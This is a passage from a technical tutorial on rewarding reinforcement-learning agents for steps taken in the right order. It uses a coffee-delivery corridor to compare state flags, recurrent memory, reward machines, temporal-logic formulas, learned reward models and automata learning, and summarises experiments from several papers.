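Suppose putting the cup down takes one step, and each move takes two steps while the agent carries the cup. Delivering the coffee then takes 16 steps, 4 to the machine and 12 back, and returns 0.9¹⁵, or about 0.206. Fetching the coffee, leaving it at the machine and walking to the office takes 11 steps. If the flag means "has fetched", this returns 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.349, so the agent does best to leave the coffee behind. If the flag means "is holding", leaving the coffee behind returns 0, so the agent carries it to the office.

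The past-looking logic can express both. "Once picked up" stays true forever after the agent picks up the cup, while "not put down since picked up" becomes false when the agent puts it down. If the designer instead wrote "not put down since in cell 0", the formula would stay true for an agent that put the cup down in cell 0, because the agent was still in that cell at the time.

A record of what the agent is holding isn't always the right one either. Somebody might hand the agent a cup in cell 5, which is fine if the designer only wants coffee but not if the agent was required to visit the machine. In the coffee-request example, the cup doesn't show whether anyone asked for it, so the robot has to remember the request. If people can withdraw requests, the record should be "not cancelled since requested".

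The choice also affects how the designer obtains the record. A gripper sensor can detect at any moment whether the agent is holding a cup, but the designer can't tell from current sensor readings that the agent fetched one earlier unless the fetching left a trace.

### How much to record, and who decides

With n separate flags, the number of states can grow by a factor of 2ⁿ. If the agent had to run ten errands in the corridor before going to the office, there could be up to 7 × 2¹⁰ = 7,168 states. With twenty errands, the maximum would be more than seven million.

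If errands count only when done in a fixed order, the designer can replace the flags with a counter from 0 to n, and ten errands then need 77 states. Ng and colleagues used such a counter in their flag-collecting task. A counter doesn't work if the errands can happen in any order, because the agent has to know which ones remain.

Some rewards need exponentially many states however they are written. Bacchus and colleagues describe a reward that depends on whether a fact was true exactly n steps ago. The state has to record the fact's value at each of the last n steps, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Their 1997 method avoids listing these states, but they acknowledge that the best policy may depend on all the recorded values, in which case solving the problem can still take exponential time.

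A more basic objection is that the designer has to know what to record. If the flag is derived from a formula, the designer still has to put that knowledge into the formula. If the coffee should also be fresh but the formula doesn't include freshness, regression will never produce a record of it. Recording extra facts just in case helps somewhat, since a good planner can ignore irrelevant ones, but it makes the state larger and covers only what the designer thought of.

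The language used to specify a reward also limits what a designer can ask for. Thiébaux and colleagues note that past-looking formulas can't express a reward for an even number of occurrences, although a single hand-written flag that flips each time could track this. No finite record is enough to reward taking equal numbers of steps left and right over walks of any length. Designers can also write the record as a reward machine, and some researchers instead learn it from data.

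### Letting a neural network remember

The designer can instead leave the record out of the state and give the agent a recurrent neural network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next. Training determines what that memory stores, so the designer doesn't have to specify it. This can repair the policy, but it can't repair a reward that doesn't depend on the coffee.

Even when the reward is correct, the network may not learn to remember the right thing. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained five kinds of network with memory and one without. They trained each with no bonus and with two different bonuses for seeing something new within an episode, called E3B and NovelD, and repeated every combination ten times. The agents had three tasks:

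- **Hidden path:** the agent has to follow an invisible path to a visible goal. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode.
- **Cue:** the agent has to look at an object near the start, walk down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. It sees only a small area around it.
- **Recall:** the agent sees ten symbols at fixed times and has to repeat them in reverse order.

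The table gives the average share of successful test episodes late in training, when the agents received their main reward only at the end.

| Network | Hidden path, no bonus | Hidden path, E3B | Cue, no bonus | Cue, E3B | Recall, no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
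| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.33 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The cue task is the closest to a skipped prerequisite. An agent that never looks at the cue can still choose correctly half the time, and without a bonus for exploring, three of the networks with memory did no better than that. With the bonus, all three succeeded in about nine episodes out of ten, so they could remember the cue well enough. These figures are averages, and individual training runs tended to end either near 0.5 or near the maximum.

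No network was reliable on all three tasks. RetNet was among the best on the hidden path with a bonus but never managed the recall task, while the GRU and LSTM networks did the opposite. A designer who relies on a network's memory therefore can't assume that success on one task will carry over to another. The experiments used one learning algorithm and tasks with few actions. No agent received an explicit record, so the experiments don't measure how much a flag would have helped.

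Malegaonkar and colleagues then changed the reward on the hidden path and found that frequent reward helped only when it depended on what the agent had to remember. When the agent earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached 0.75 and 0.67 without an exploration bonus. When it instead earned a tiny amount for returning to squares it had already visited, every network with memory fell to between 0.02 and 0.07.

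A small penalty for wrong steps was even worse. The agent could avoid the penalty by following the path, so the best possible return was unchanged. But without an exploration bonus, every network's success rate fell to 0. The agents stayed on squares they had found to be safe and never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. With either exploration bonus they started moving again, even though NovelD's bonus was smaller than the penalty.

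In a longer version of the corridor, a penalty for each step could have a similar effect, even with the coffee flag. Until the agent has delivered its first coffee, the behaviour with the smallest total penalty it has found may be to walk into the office without coffee and end the episode.

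## Writing the order down as a reward machine or a temporal formula

A designer can write down the order of the steps and give it to the agent, rather than rely on training to teach the agent what to remember. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that people program rewards, even for robots in the real world. Learning algorithms usually treat that program as a black box that returns a number after each step, but it often contains the stages of the task. An agent that can see those stages doesn't have to discover them by trial and error.

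*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a format called the *reward machine*, and their 2020 paper simplified its definition.

### The parts of a reward machine

A reward machine runs alongside the environment and tracks how far the agent has got. The designer supplies:

- a finite set of machine states, which correspond to stages of the task, with one of them marked as the start
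- final stages, if any, which end the episode
- a list of events that matter for the task, such as picking up coffee
- a *labelling function* L(s, a, s′), which takes a single step in the environment and returns the events that occurred on it
- a transition function δ(u, σ), which gives the next stage when the machine is in stage u and the set of events σ occurs
- a reward function for each stage

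At each step, the labelling function returns the events that occurred. The machine then outputs a reward and either moves to another stage or stays in the current one.

Each stage can have its own state-based reward function. Toro Icarte and colleagues use this for a simulated running robot, which gets a reward of 1,000 for each lap and a small penalty at every step based on the force it applies to its joints. In a *simple* reward machine, which is enough for the corridor, the reward is just a number that depends on the stage and the events.

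### Tracing the two walks

The reward machine for the corridor has a "no coffee" stage, where it starts, a "coffee" stage and a final stage called "over". It follows three rules:

| Stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Agent picks up coffee | Coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Agent enters the office | Over | 0 |
| Coffee | Agent enters the office | Over | 1 |

In every other case, the stage stays the same and the reward is 0. On the two walks from cell 4, this happens:

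| Walk | Step | Move | Event | Stage afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 4 to 5 | None | No coffee | 0 |
| Direct | 2 | 5 to 6 | Office | Over | 0 |
| Intended | 1–3 | 4 to 1 | None | No coffee | 0 |
| Intended | 4 | 1 to 0 | Coffee | Coffee | 0 |
| Intended | 5–9 | 0 to 5 | None | Coffee | 0 |
| Intended | 10 | 5 to 6 | Office | Over | 1 |

Both walks end with the same move, but the reward machine is in a different stage in each walk at that point. The stage serves the same purpose as the coffee flag, so the returns are the same as with the flag.

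The reward depends on the history of cells visited, but it depends only on the current state once the state includes the stage as well as the cell. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that this holds for any environment and any reward machine, and that each policy has the same return under either description. Any standard learning algorithm therefore works, as long as the agent can observe both the cell and the stage.

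Unlike a flag, the machine lets the designer write more complicated rules in the same format. For example, a rule that moves the machine from "coffee" back to "no coffee" when the agent puts down the cup changes the requirement from having fetched the coffee to holding it. A machine can also loop, so that it gives a reward for each complete round of a patrol and then starts again.

### When the agent reaches the office too early

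The designer must also decide what happens when an event comes too early. The rules above end the episode with no reward if the agent enters the office without coffee. The designer could instead impose a penalty, or ignore the visit so that the machine stays in "no coffee" and the agent can walk on. In the corridor, fetching the coffee is the best policy in all these cases, because the agent never earns anything by arriving without it. The choice still affects how quickly the agent learns, and in other layouts it changes what the agent learns to do.

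Ignoring mistakes lets the agent keep its progress. Suppose a task requires four events in a fixed order, and an untrained agent has a one in three chance of triggering the right event each time. If a wrong event ends the episode, the agent completes the task in one episode out of 81 on average. If wrong events have no effect, it completes the task after an average of 12 events.

This advantage doesn't hold in the corridor, where an agent that moves at random makes its first delivery after 68 steps on average if early arrivals have no effect, and after 60 if they end the episode. Ending the episode is faster because the next one starts in cell 4, which is closer to the coffee than the office is.

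Ending the episode can also make the task impossible. If the office is in cell 2 and the agent has to walk through it to reach the coffee, ending the episode at the first entry means the agent can never deliver anything. If the machine ignores the first entry, the agent can deliver in 6 steps, for a return of 0.590. If the first entry incurs a penalty but the episode continues, the agent will fetch the coffee only if the penalty is below about 0.656. Above that, it does best to stay out of the office.

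A penalty is useful when the agent would otherwise gain by ending the episode. Suppose each step in the original corridor subtracts 0.1 from the reward. Walking straight to the office then returns −0.19 and delivering coffee returns about −0.264, so the agent skips the coffee. A further penalty of 0.1 for arriving without coffee lowers the return of the direct walk to −0.28, so delivering coffee is best again.

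*Lecture 2*, Alechina and Logan's slides on reward machines, gives −∞ as an example of the negative reward for a violation. An infinite penalty works only if the agent can be certain of avoiding violations. If the agent sometimes slips and moves the wrong way, every policy has some chance of taking it into the office without coffee. Every policy then has an expected return of −∞, so the agent cannot use returns to choose between them. A large finite penalty avoids this problem but may discourage exploration, as even a small one did in the hidden-path experiments of Malegaonkar and colleagues.

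Researchers have used all these responses. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' coffee task, visiting the office early has no effect, but breaking a decoration ends the episode without reward. In their Minecraft-style tasks, anything may happen between the required events, as they specify in the supplement to the 2018 paper. The supplement also lists tasks in which the agent must touch coloured balls in order, and in two of them it fails as soon as it touches a ball of any other colour.

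Corazza, Gavran and Neider (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, describe a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and then go to a market. An agent that takes the steps in the wrong order earns nothing, but it can still go back for the missing step. Walking into a trap ends the episode with no reward. Their farming task penalises the agent for breaking the sequence of planting, watering, harvesting and selling. The researchers chose one response to steps taken out of order for each task and didn't test the alternatives, so their results don't show which response is best.

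### The same requirement as a formula

Instead of listing the stages, a designer can state the requirement in a temporal logic and have a program construct the stages. *Non-Markovian Rewards Expressed in LTL* (Camacho, Chen and colleagues, 2018) uses a logic whose formulas refer to later steps, starting from the beginning of the episode, whereas the formulas in Bacchus and colleagues' work refer to earlier steps. "Eventually φ" means that φ is true now or at some later step. "φ until ψ" means that ψ is true at some step and φ is true at every step before it.

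The *precedence condition* for the corridor, that no delivery counts until the agent has fetched coffee, becomes "not office until coffee". On its own, this would also accept an agent that picks up the coffee and never delivers it. The full requirement is therefore

(eventually office) and (not office until coffee).

To turn this into a machine, one can work out what is left to satisfy after each step:

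| Still to satisfy | After coffee | After office | After neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Eventually office) and (not office until coffee) | Eventually office | False | Unchanged |
| Eventually office | Unchanged | True | Unchanged |

Each different remainder becomes a stage. The result is a *finite automaton*, a device that reads the events step by step and accepts or rejects the episode. "True" and "false" are its final stages, because no later event can change them. If it gives a reward of 1 for reaching "true" and 0 for everything else, it behaves exactly like the reward machine in the trace.

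The wording of the formula determines how the machine responds to an early event. "Eventually (coffee and eventually office)" sounds like the same requirement, but visiting the office first leaves the formula unchanged, so the resulting machine ignores the visit.

In an example from Camacho and colleagues, an assistive robot earns a reward of 100 for making sure that a patient takes medication after lunch. Their formula is "(eventually medication) and (not medication until lunch)", and an early dose makes it permanently false. Under a looser formula that only required a dose at some point after lunch, the robot would still earn its reward if the patient took one dose before lunch and another afterwards.

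The strict formula accepts a dose taken on the same step as lunch, because "until" restricts only the steps before lunch. It also stays true once it has become true, so in Camacho and colleagues' construction the robot would earn another 100 on every later step. To reward only the first dose, they give a second formula that is true only at the step when the patient takes it.

The automaton can be much larger than the formula. Programs usually first build an automaton that can follow several possibilities at once, then convert it to one that is always in a single stage. Each step can increase the size exponentially, so Camacho and colleagues and Alechina and Logan both warn that the final size is, in the worst case, double exponential in the length of the formula. A larger automaton also gives the agent more to learn, because it has to learn what to do in every combination of environment state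 and stage. The formula for the corridor avoids this growth because it has only four possible remainders, but a long list of interacting requirements may not.

Alechina and Logan point out that an optimal policy for such a machine will satisfy the formula, if any policy can. This is a stronger guarantee than a bonus gives, but it applies only to optimal policies, so an agent whose training stops early may still violate the formula. Even an agent that satisfies the formula may do something the designer forgot to exclude.

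### One step, an update for every stage

An agent that can read the reward machine can learn more from each step. Suppose it walks from cell 5 into the office without coffee. An ordinary learner finds out only that this move earns nothing. An agent that can read the machine's rules can also work out that the same move with coffee would have earned a reward of 1, and it can learn from that even if it has never picked up coffee.

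Toro Icarte and colleagues call this *counterfactual experience*. After each real step from s to s′ under action a, the method does the following:

1. The labelling function reports the events on that step.
2. For every stage u, the machine's rules give the next stage u′ and the reward r that would have followed if the machine had been in u.
3. The agent updates its estimate for taking action a in the pair (s, u) as though it had experienced each of these cases. In Q-learning, the estimate moves towards r + γ max Q(s′, u′, a′), where the maximum is over the next action a′, or towards r alone if the episode would have ended.

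Suppose that all estimates in the corridor start at 0 and that each update sets an estimate equal to its target. After one direct walk, the estimate for moving right from cell 5 with coffee is 1. After a second, the estimate for moving right from cell 4 with coffee is 0.9. The agent has now learned how to finish the delivery from cell 4, even though both episodes failed.

The method assumes that the stage does not affect how the environment responds to an action. If the agent moves more slowly while carrying a cup, a step it took empty-handed is not a valid example of a step with coffee, and the environment's own state would have to include whether the agent is carrying one. Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, Q-learning with counterfactual experience converges to an optimal policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

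They also use the machine to create shaping rewards automatically. They calculate the best return from each stage as if the agent could trigger any event in a single step, and use the negative of that return as the stage's potential. For the corridor, the potentials are −0.9 for "no coffee", −1 for "coffee" and 0 for "over".

Like any potential-based shaping, these rewards add the same total to every walk from the start, here 0.9, so the intended walk still earns more than the others by the same margin. Individual rewards can look wrong in a training log, however. For example, the agent earns a shaping reward of 0.9 for entering the office without coffee, even though it has failed.

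### Experiments in the office and the Minecraft-style world

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested these methods on an office floor with four tasks: deliver coffee, deliver mail, patrol four marked places, and deliver both coffee and mail. In every task, the agent also had to avoid breaking decorations. The agent switched to a different task after each episode. They compared three learning methods, with and without shaping:

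- ordinary Q-learning over pairs of environment state and stage
- Q-learning with counterfactual experience
- a hierarchical method, which learns a separate skill for each move from one stage to another and a further policy that chooses between the skills

They ran each method 60 times and measured the average reward per step as a share of what the best policy earns. With counterfactual experience, the agent quickly reached the best policy on all four tasks and learned much faster than with ordinary Q-learning. The hierarchical method improved faster at first but settled on a worse policy. Each of its skills is trained only to finish its own stage quickly, so the agent goes to the nearest coffee machine even when a different one would make the whole trip shorter.

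In the 2018 version of the experiment, Toro Icarte and colleagues ran each method 30 times for 50,000 steps. An earlier form of counterfactual learning found the best policy within those steps, but ordinary Q-learning did not.

The Minecraft-style world has ten tasks that involve collecting materials and using tools. To make a plank, for example, the agent has to get wood and then use a toolshed. Where the order of two steps didn't matter, the reward machine allowed either order. The 2020 experiment used ten random maps with six runs on each. The methods ranked as they had in the office, but the gaps were much larger, and Toro Icarte and colleagues describe ordinary Q-learning as "hopeless" there.

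The faster methods need fewer steps in the environment but more computation for each step, because they update every stage of every task. These are the average running times without shaping:

| Experiment | Ordinary Q-learning | Counterfactual experience | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office, one task | 2.5 seconds | 11.9 seconds | 16.1 seconds |
| Office, four tasks | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
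| Minecraft-style, one task | 0.9 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| Minecraft-style, ten tasks | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |

The extra computation is worthwhile for a physical robot, whose steps are slow and expensive, but less so in a fast simulation if ordinary Q-learning would learn the task anyway.

Counterfactual experience also isn't always the best choice. The hierarchical method worked best when the simulated robot had to run in one direction past a series of checkpoints. Only the last checkpoint earned a large reward, so imagining the other stages rarely gave the agent anything to learn from. When the robot had to run back and forth between two points, it completed about nine laps with counterfactual experience and about six with the hierarchical method, because with the latter it ran at full speed into each turn and overshot.

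All the methods in these experiments received the correct reward and could observe the stage, so the results show that agents learn faster when they can use the machine's structure. The experiments didn't measure how often an agent would have skipped a step if the reward had tested only the final event.

### When the reward varies

A standard reward machine always gives the same reward for the same sequence of events. Corazza and colleagues describe a mining task in which the reward depends on the purity of the ore and on market prices, so two identical trips can earn different rewards. They therefore introduce the *stochastic reward machine*, which draws each reward from a probability distribution.

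Their agent doesn't receive the machine in advance. It gets the labelling function and a limit on how much the rewards vary, and infers the machine while it trains:

1. It acts according to its current guess at the machine and records the events and rewards of each episode.
2. If a reward falls too far from what the guess predicts, it first tries to correct the average rewards without changing the stages.
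3. If that fails, it searches for the smallest machine that fits all the episodes that contradicted its guesses, and then re-estimates the average rewards.

Corazza and colleagues prove that this leads to an optimal policy in the long run if the variation never hides a difference between average rewards that the agent needs to detect.

They compared the new method with an existing one for fixed rewards and with a simpler approach that replays each surprising episode and averages the results. They ran each method ten times. In the mining task, the new method reached the best policy faster than the averaging approach. The method for fixed rewards ran out of time because it kept adding stages to explain random variation. In the farming task, only the new method succeeded. The averaging approach needed five samples of each surprising episode, but the same episode rarely occurred twice. When the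 researchers removed the variation from the rewards, all three methods did equally well.

These results are relevant to a designer worried about skipped steps only if the rewards already depend on the order, because the agent learns whatever rule produces the rewards. If the market gave a reward for ore obtained without equipment, the agent would learn a reward machine that does the same.

### Building machines from language and images

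To write a reward machine by hand, somebody has to specify the stages and program the labelling function, often with access to the environment's internal data. *RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to specify the stages and a model that interprets images to produce the labels.

The language model reads descriptions of the tasks, lists the events they involve and writes a machine for each task. The image model then examines recorded episodes and marks when each event occurs. Because these labels can be wrong, the agent tracks a probability for each stage instead of treating one stage as certain.

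Parac and colleagues tested the language model ten times on each of 12 tasks. In 114 of the 120 attempts, it produced a machine that behaved exactly like one written by an expert. The other six machines were malformed. When the model also received the expert's list of events, all 120 machines were correct. The task descriptions stated the order plainly, for example "Go to a red triangle, then a green triangle, then a blue triangle", so the test doesn't show whether a language model would supply a prerequisite that the designer left unstated.

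They then trained agents on recorded episodes and compared the method with three alternatives that don't use reward machines. The first imitates the recorded behaviour, the second uses the image model to estimate progress through the whole task, and the third uses it to check whether the task is complete. The table gives average success rates over five training runs for some of the tasks where order matters.

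| Task | Imitation | Estimated progress | Judged completion | RM-VLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit red, green and blue triangles in order (grid) | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Visit six objects, with red before blue before green (grid) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Close a drawer and a window, then lock both (robot arm) | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.53 |
| Pick up red, green and blue boxes in order (3D rooms) | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
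| Pick up six objects, with red before blue before green (3D rooms) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

RM-VLM did better than every alternative on all 12 tasks. Labelling errors probably explain its weak result with the drawer and window, because success rose to 0.97 when the agent received correct labels.

These agents trained with machines written by experts, not the ones the language model produced. The success rates therefore measure how well the image model supplies the events. The 114 correct machines are separate evidence of how well the language model writes the rules. Parac and colleagues also needed some correctly labelled episodes to estimate how often the image model makes mistakes.

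A smaller test helps explain why asking about the whole task works badly. Parac and colleagues gave the image model shuffled pictures from successful episodes of "reach a triangle, then reach a circle" and had it estimate the agent's progress in each. The correlation between its estimates and the true order was 0.54. When objects turned yellow after the agent visited them, so that each picture showed which steps were done, the correlation rose to 0.88. When the researchers split the episodes at the point where the agent reached the triangle and treated the two parts separately, it was 0.99. The image model could estimate progress well when something else kept track of the earlier step.

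### Patterns that need more than a finite number of stages

A reward machine stores only its current stage, so it can detect only *regular* patterns in a history, the ones a finite automaton can recognise. These include fixed sequences, choices, loops and prohibitions, which cover most simple prerequisites.

A reward machine cannot count without limit. Suppose people can request any number of coffees, and a robot should earn a reward for a delivery only if a request is still waiting. If at most three requests can be waiting at once, the machine needs only four stages, for zero to three waiting requests. With no limit, any finite machine must eventually use the same stage for two different numbers of waiting requests. It will then reward a delivery that nobody requested or fail to reward one that somebody did.

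Some extensions add memory. *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) introduces machines with counters that can rise without limit but can't fall below zero, which would handle the waiting requests. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a stack, from which the machine removes the most recent item first. A designer could use the stack to require an agent to close any number of boxes in the reverse of the order it opened them. With either extension, the agent may have to learn how to act for an unlimited number of memory contents.

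A more common difficulty is choosing the right events. In the corridor, "entered cell 0" and "picked up coffee" happen together until the coffee machine runs out. After that, a reward machine that uses "entered cell 0" will still move to its "coffee" stage and reward the agent for arriving without coffee, even though its rules put the steps in the right order.

Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge that reward machines don't solve the general problem of rewards that differ from what the designer intended, and that their methods assume perfect event detectors. They suggest, as one direction, that the designer specify only the stages and the transitions between them, while the agent learns from demonstrations how much reward each stage should give.

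## Learning the order from judged or labelled trajectories

A flag, a formula and a hand-written reward machine all require the designer to know which earlier steps matter, and sometimes nobody can list them. Early and colleagues give the example of a gymnastics or aerobatics display, where it is hard to define where each manoeuvre starts and ends, but judges can still score the whole performance. In the corridor, someone who would never think to write "visit the machine first" would still notice that the agent had arrived without coffee.

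In *reward modelling*, people score trajectories or choose the better of two, and a *reward model* is trained to predict their judgements. Its predictions then serve as the reward while the agent trains.

Judgements can teach an order only if people see enough of each episode. A clip of the last two moves in the corridor looks the same for the direct walk and the coffee walk, unless the cup is visible. But *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that when people judge full trajectories, it is harder to work out which part of the behaviour deserved the credit.

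### Why adding up scores for single steps fails

The standard reward model scores each step using only the state and action, then adds up the scores to predict the judgement of the whole trajectory. The last move into the office therefore gets the same score whether or not the agent has coffee. The model can still give the walk with coffee a higher total by giving a high score to the coffee machine, which amounts to learning a bonus.

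This stops working once people judge a third walk, in which the agent goes to the machine and is back in cell 4 when time runs out. Suppose a delivery with coffee deserves 1 and everything else deserves 0:

| Walk from cell 4 | Moves | Label | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the office | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
| To the machine and back to cell 4 | 8 | 0 | 1/3 |
| To the machine and then to the office | 10 | 1 | 2/3 |

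The last walk consists of exactly the ten moves in the other two walks combined, so a model that adds up a score for each move must predict that its value is the sum of theirs. But the last walk is labelled 1 and the other two are labelled 0. If people label each walk equally often, the predictions with the smallest squared error are the ones in the table, however many labels are collected. Without discounting, an agent trained on these scores would also earn another third of a point for every extra trip to the machine.

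Learning from comparisons has the same problem. As with any state-based reward, no set of scores can rank one trip to the machine above both no trips and two trips. If people express these two preferences equally often, the usual statistical model fits best when the round trip's total score is 0, which gives each preference a probability of 50%.

Researchers still use this kind of model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) chooses which comparisons to show people, but its reward model adds up a separate score for each state. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), users also give reasons for their choices, but the reward depends only on the current state and action. If a user explained that the agent forgot the coffee, and the state didn't include the coffee, the reward could not reflect the complaint.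 *PrefMoE* (2026) notes that human preferences often depend on what happened earlier, and describes a shift towards models that read whole sequences.

### A reward model with a memory

Early and colleagues made this change in 2022. In their formulation, the reward at each step depends on the state, the action and a hidden state h, which is updated after every step:

h′ = δ(h, s, a), and the return is the sum of R(s, a, h′).

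The program has to learn both δ, which determines what to remember, and R, which determines what to reward. Its training data contain only the trajectories and their total returns, with no label for the key.

In the Key task, the agent takes 100 steps of length 0.1, with some random error, inside a square with sides of length 1. Once it has the key, it earns 1 for every step it spends in the treasure zone, but its state doesn't include whether it has the key.

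Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories by choosing actions at random. They kept generating until half of the trajectories reached the treasure with the key, a quarter got the key but not the treasure, and a quarter never got the key. They then trained four models, each ten times:

- The first has no memory and adds up independent scores.
- The second uses an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, to read the trajectory and predict its total return. The reward for a step is the change in that prediction when the step is added.
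- The third uses an LSTM to predict a reward at every step and adds up the rewards.
- The fourth works like the third, but the part that predicts the reward also receives the latest step directly, so the memory only has to keep track of earlier ones.

The table gives the mean squared errors on trajectories that the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Error in total return | Error in reward per step |
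|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| LSTM, predicts return | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| LSTM, predicts rewards | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| LSTM, predicts rewards and receives latest step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The model that predicted returns best was hardly better than the one without memory at predicting individual rewards, which are what an agent trains on. A designer who checks only whether a model reproduces people's overall scores could therefore choose the wrong one.

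During the agent's training, the reward model supplies the reward and adds its memory to the state the agent observes. This repairs both the reward and the policy, as the coffee flag did in the corridor. The memory is two numbers. In the Key task, their values before and after the agent got the key formed separate groups, although nobody had labelled that event.

Early and colleagues scored the trained agents with the true reward rule. They plotted the results for Key as learning curves without giving numbers. Across their five tasks, agents trained with the fourth model came closest to agents that had the true reward and the true hidden information.

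Early and colleagues do give figures for a task with a simulated lunar lander, which has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad and then take off and hover. With all three LSTM models, agents learned to collect the full reward of 49 for staying on the pad. Only those trained with the fourth model reliably went on to hover, and they earned up to about 200 for hovering. Training the reward models was also less dependable on this task. About half the runs got stuck at a high error, and the paper reports reconstruction errors only for the best five of ten.

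The program that labelled the trajectories gave each one an exact number. People find it easier to compare trajectories than to score them, can label far fewer episodes, and make mistakes. Of these differences, Early and colleagues tested only mistakes, which they simulated by swapping labels between trajectories. On almost every measure, at least 30% of the labels had to be swapped before the fourth model did as badly as the memoryless model with correct labels. That is encouraging, but human errors may be less random than swaps. For example, if judges often fail to notice a missing key, those mistakes will all favour the agent that skips it.

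Like counterfactual experience with reward machines, the method also assumes that the hidden information doesn't affect how the environment responds to the agent's actions.

### Testing the model with hand-written episodes

Early and colleagues also wrote four episodes of the Key task by hand, which they call *probes*, and followed the memory of their best model through each one. In two of them, the agent starts on different sides of the square, gets the key and then stays in the treasure zone. In a third, it passes through the treasure zone before it has the key, then gets the key and comes back. The memory tracked all three correctly.

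In the last probe, the agent went to the treasure without the key and stayed there. The model's memory was correct at first, but it gradually drifted to the values that represent being in the treasure zone with the key, for which the model gives a reward. An agent could therefore have earned reward by skipping the key and waiting.

This model predicted rewards best of the ten, and models of its type had an average error of 0.001. The test trajectories did not expose the fault because they came from the same random process as the training data. Early and colleagues suspect that this process rarely produced episodes in which the agent spent a long time in the treasure zone without the key. The agent lacked the key in up to a quarter of the trajectories, but the selection did not require it to visit the treasure in any of those. Time spent in the treasure zone was therefore a good sign that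 the agent had the key, and the model seems to have learned to rely on that sign.

### How a contradiction reveals a missing stage

A neural network's memory is hard to inspect. Another approach is to learn a reward machine, whose stages a person can read. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use an algorithm called L*, which Angluin published in 1987. It involves a learner and a teacher who knows the correct machine, and the learner can make two kinds of request:

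- In a *membership query*, the learner presents a sequence of events and the teacher gives the rewards for it.
- In an *equivalence query*, the learner presents its current guess at the machine. The teacher either confirms it or gives a counterexample, which is a sequence for which the guess produces the wrong rewards.

Suppose the learner starts with the simplest possible machine for the corridor, which has one stage and always gives 0. It then sees three short traces:

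| Trace | Predicted rewards | Actual rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Office | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Coffee, office | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

The third trace contradicts the prediction. Changing the reward for "office" to 1 would not fix it, because an office visit earned 0 in the first trace. A machine always gives the same reward for the same event in the same stage, so it must have been in different stages during the two office visits. The only earlier difference was the coffee, so "coffee" must lead to a new stage. This same-ending pair of office visits is the evidence that the machine needs memory.

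L* does this systematically with a table. Each row is a history, and each column is a possible continuation. Two histories can share a stage only if they led to the same rewards for every continuation in the table. "Nothing yet" and "coffee" look identical before the third trace, but the continuation "office" separates them. The algorithm then has to determine where a second coffee leads, so it queries "coffee, coffee, office". A reward of 1 at the end means the second coffee can leave the machine in the same stage.

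In practice, nobody may know the correct machine well enough to answer an equivalence query. Rens, Raskin and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models*, replace the teacher with the environment. Their agent knows how its actions affect the environment but not what earns reward:

1. For each membership query, it plans how to make the required events happen, and tries repeatedly until they do.
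2. When the table is complete, it builds a machine and works out the best policy for it.
3. If that policy would earn less than an expert says is achievable, the machine must be wrong. The agent then acts at random until it finds a counterexample.
4. Otherwise, it follows the policy until a reward differs from the prediction, and then returns to step 1.

These steps catch guesses that give too little reward as well as guesses that give too much. If the first guess for the corridor never gives any reward, an expert who knows that some reward is achievable can tell that the guess is wrong. If the first guess gives a reward for every arrival at the office, the agent walks straight there and receives no reward, which is a counterexample to the guess.

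Rens and colleagues prove that random actions will eventually expose any wrong machine if the agent can always reset to the start, but they don't guarantee that this will happen quickly. A machine can stay wrong about sequences that the agent's current policy never produces if that policy earns the rewards that the machine predicts.

Rens and colleagues tested the method on three small problems. In one, a robot must ask people in two offices what they want, collect mail or a doughnut, and deliver it to the right person. The method learned the correct machine each time and earned much more than a neural network that received counts of past events. Such counts can't show order, since "map, treasure, map" and "treasure, map, map" give the same totals. They intended the network only as a reasonable comparison, so the result does not show that L* would beat a network with a proper memory.

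The agent needed an average of 835 membership queries on the treasure-map problem and 6,060 on the office problem. That is feasible when the environment supplies the answers, but then the environment's reward already enforces the order and only the agent has to discover it. A designer who can't write such a reward would need a person to answer the queries, and few people would answer 6,060 of them. Somebody also has to list the events in advance, because queries can only mention events on that list.

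### Learning a machine from comparisons

People often find it easier to compare two sequences than to assign a number to one. In *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023) adapt L* to use such comparisons. Their algorithm, REMAP, fills the table with unknowns instead of numbers.

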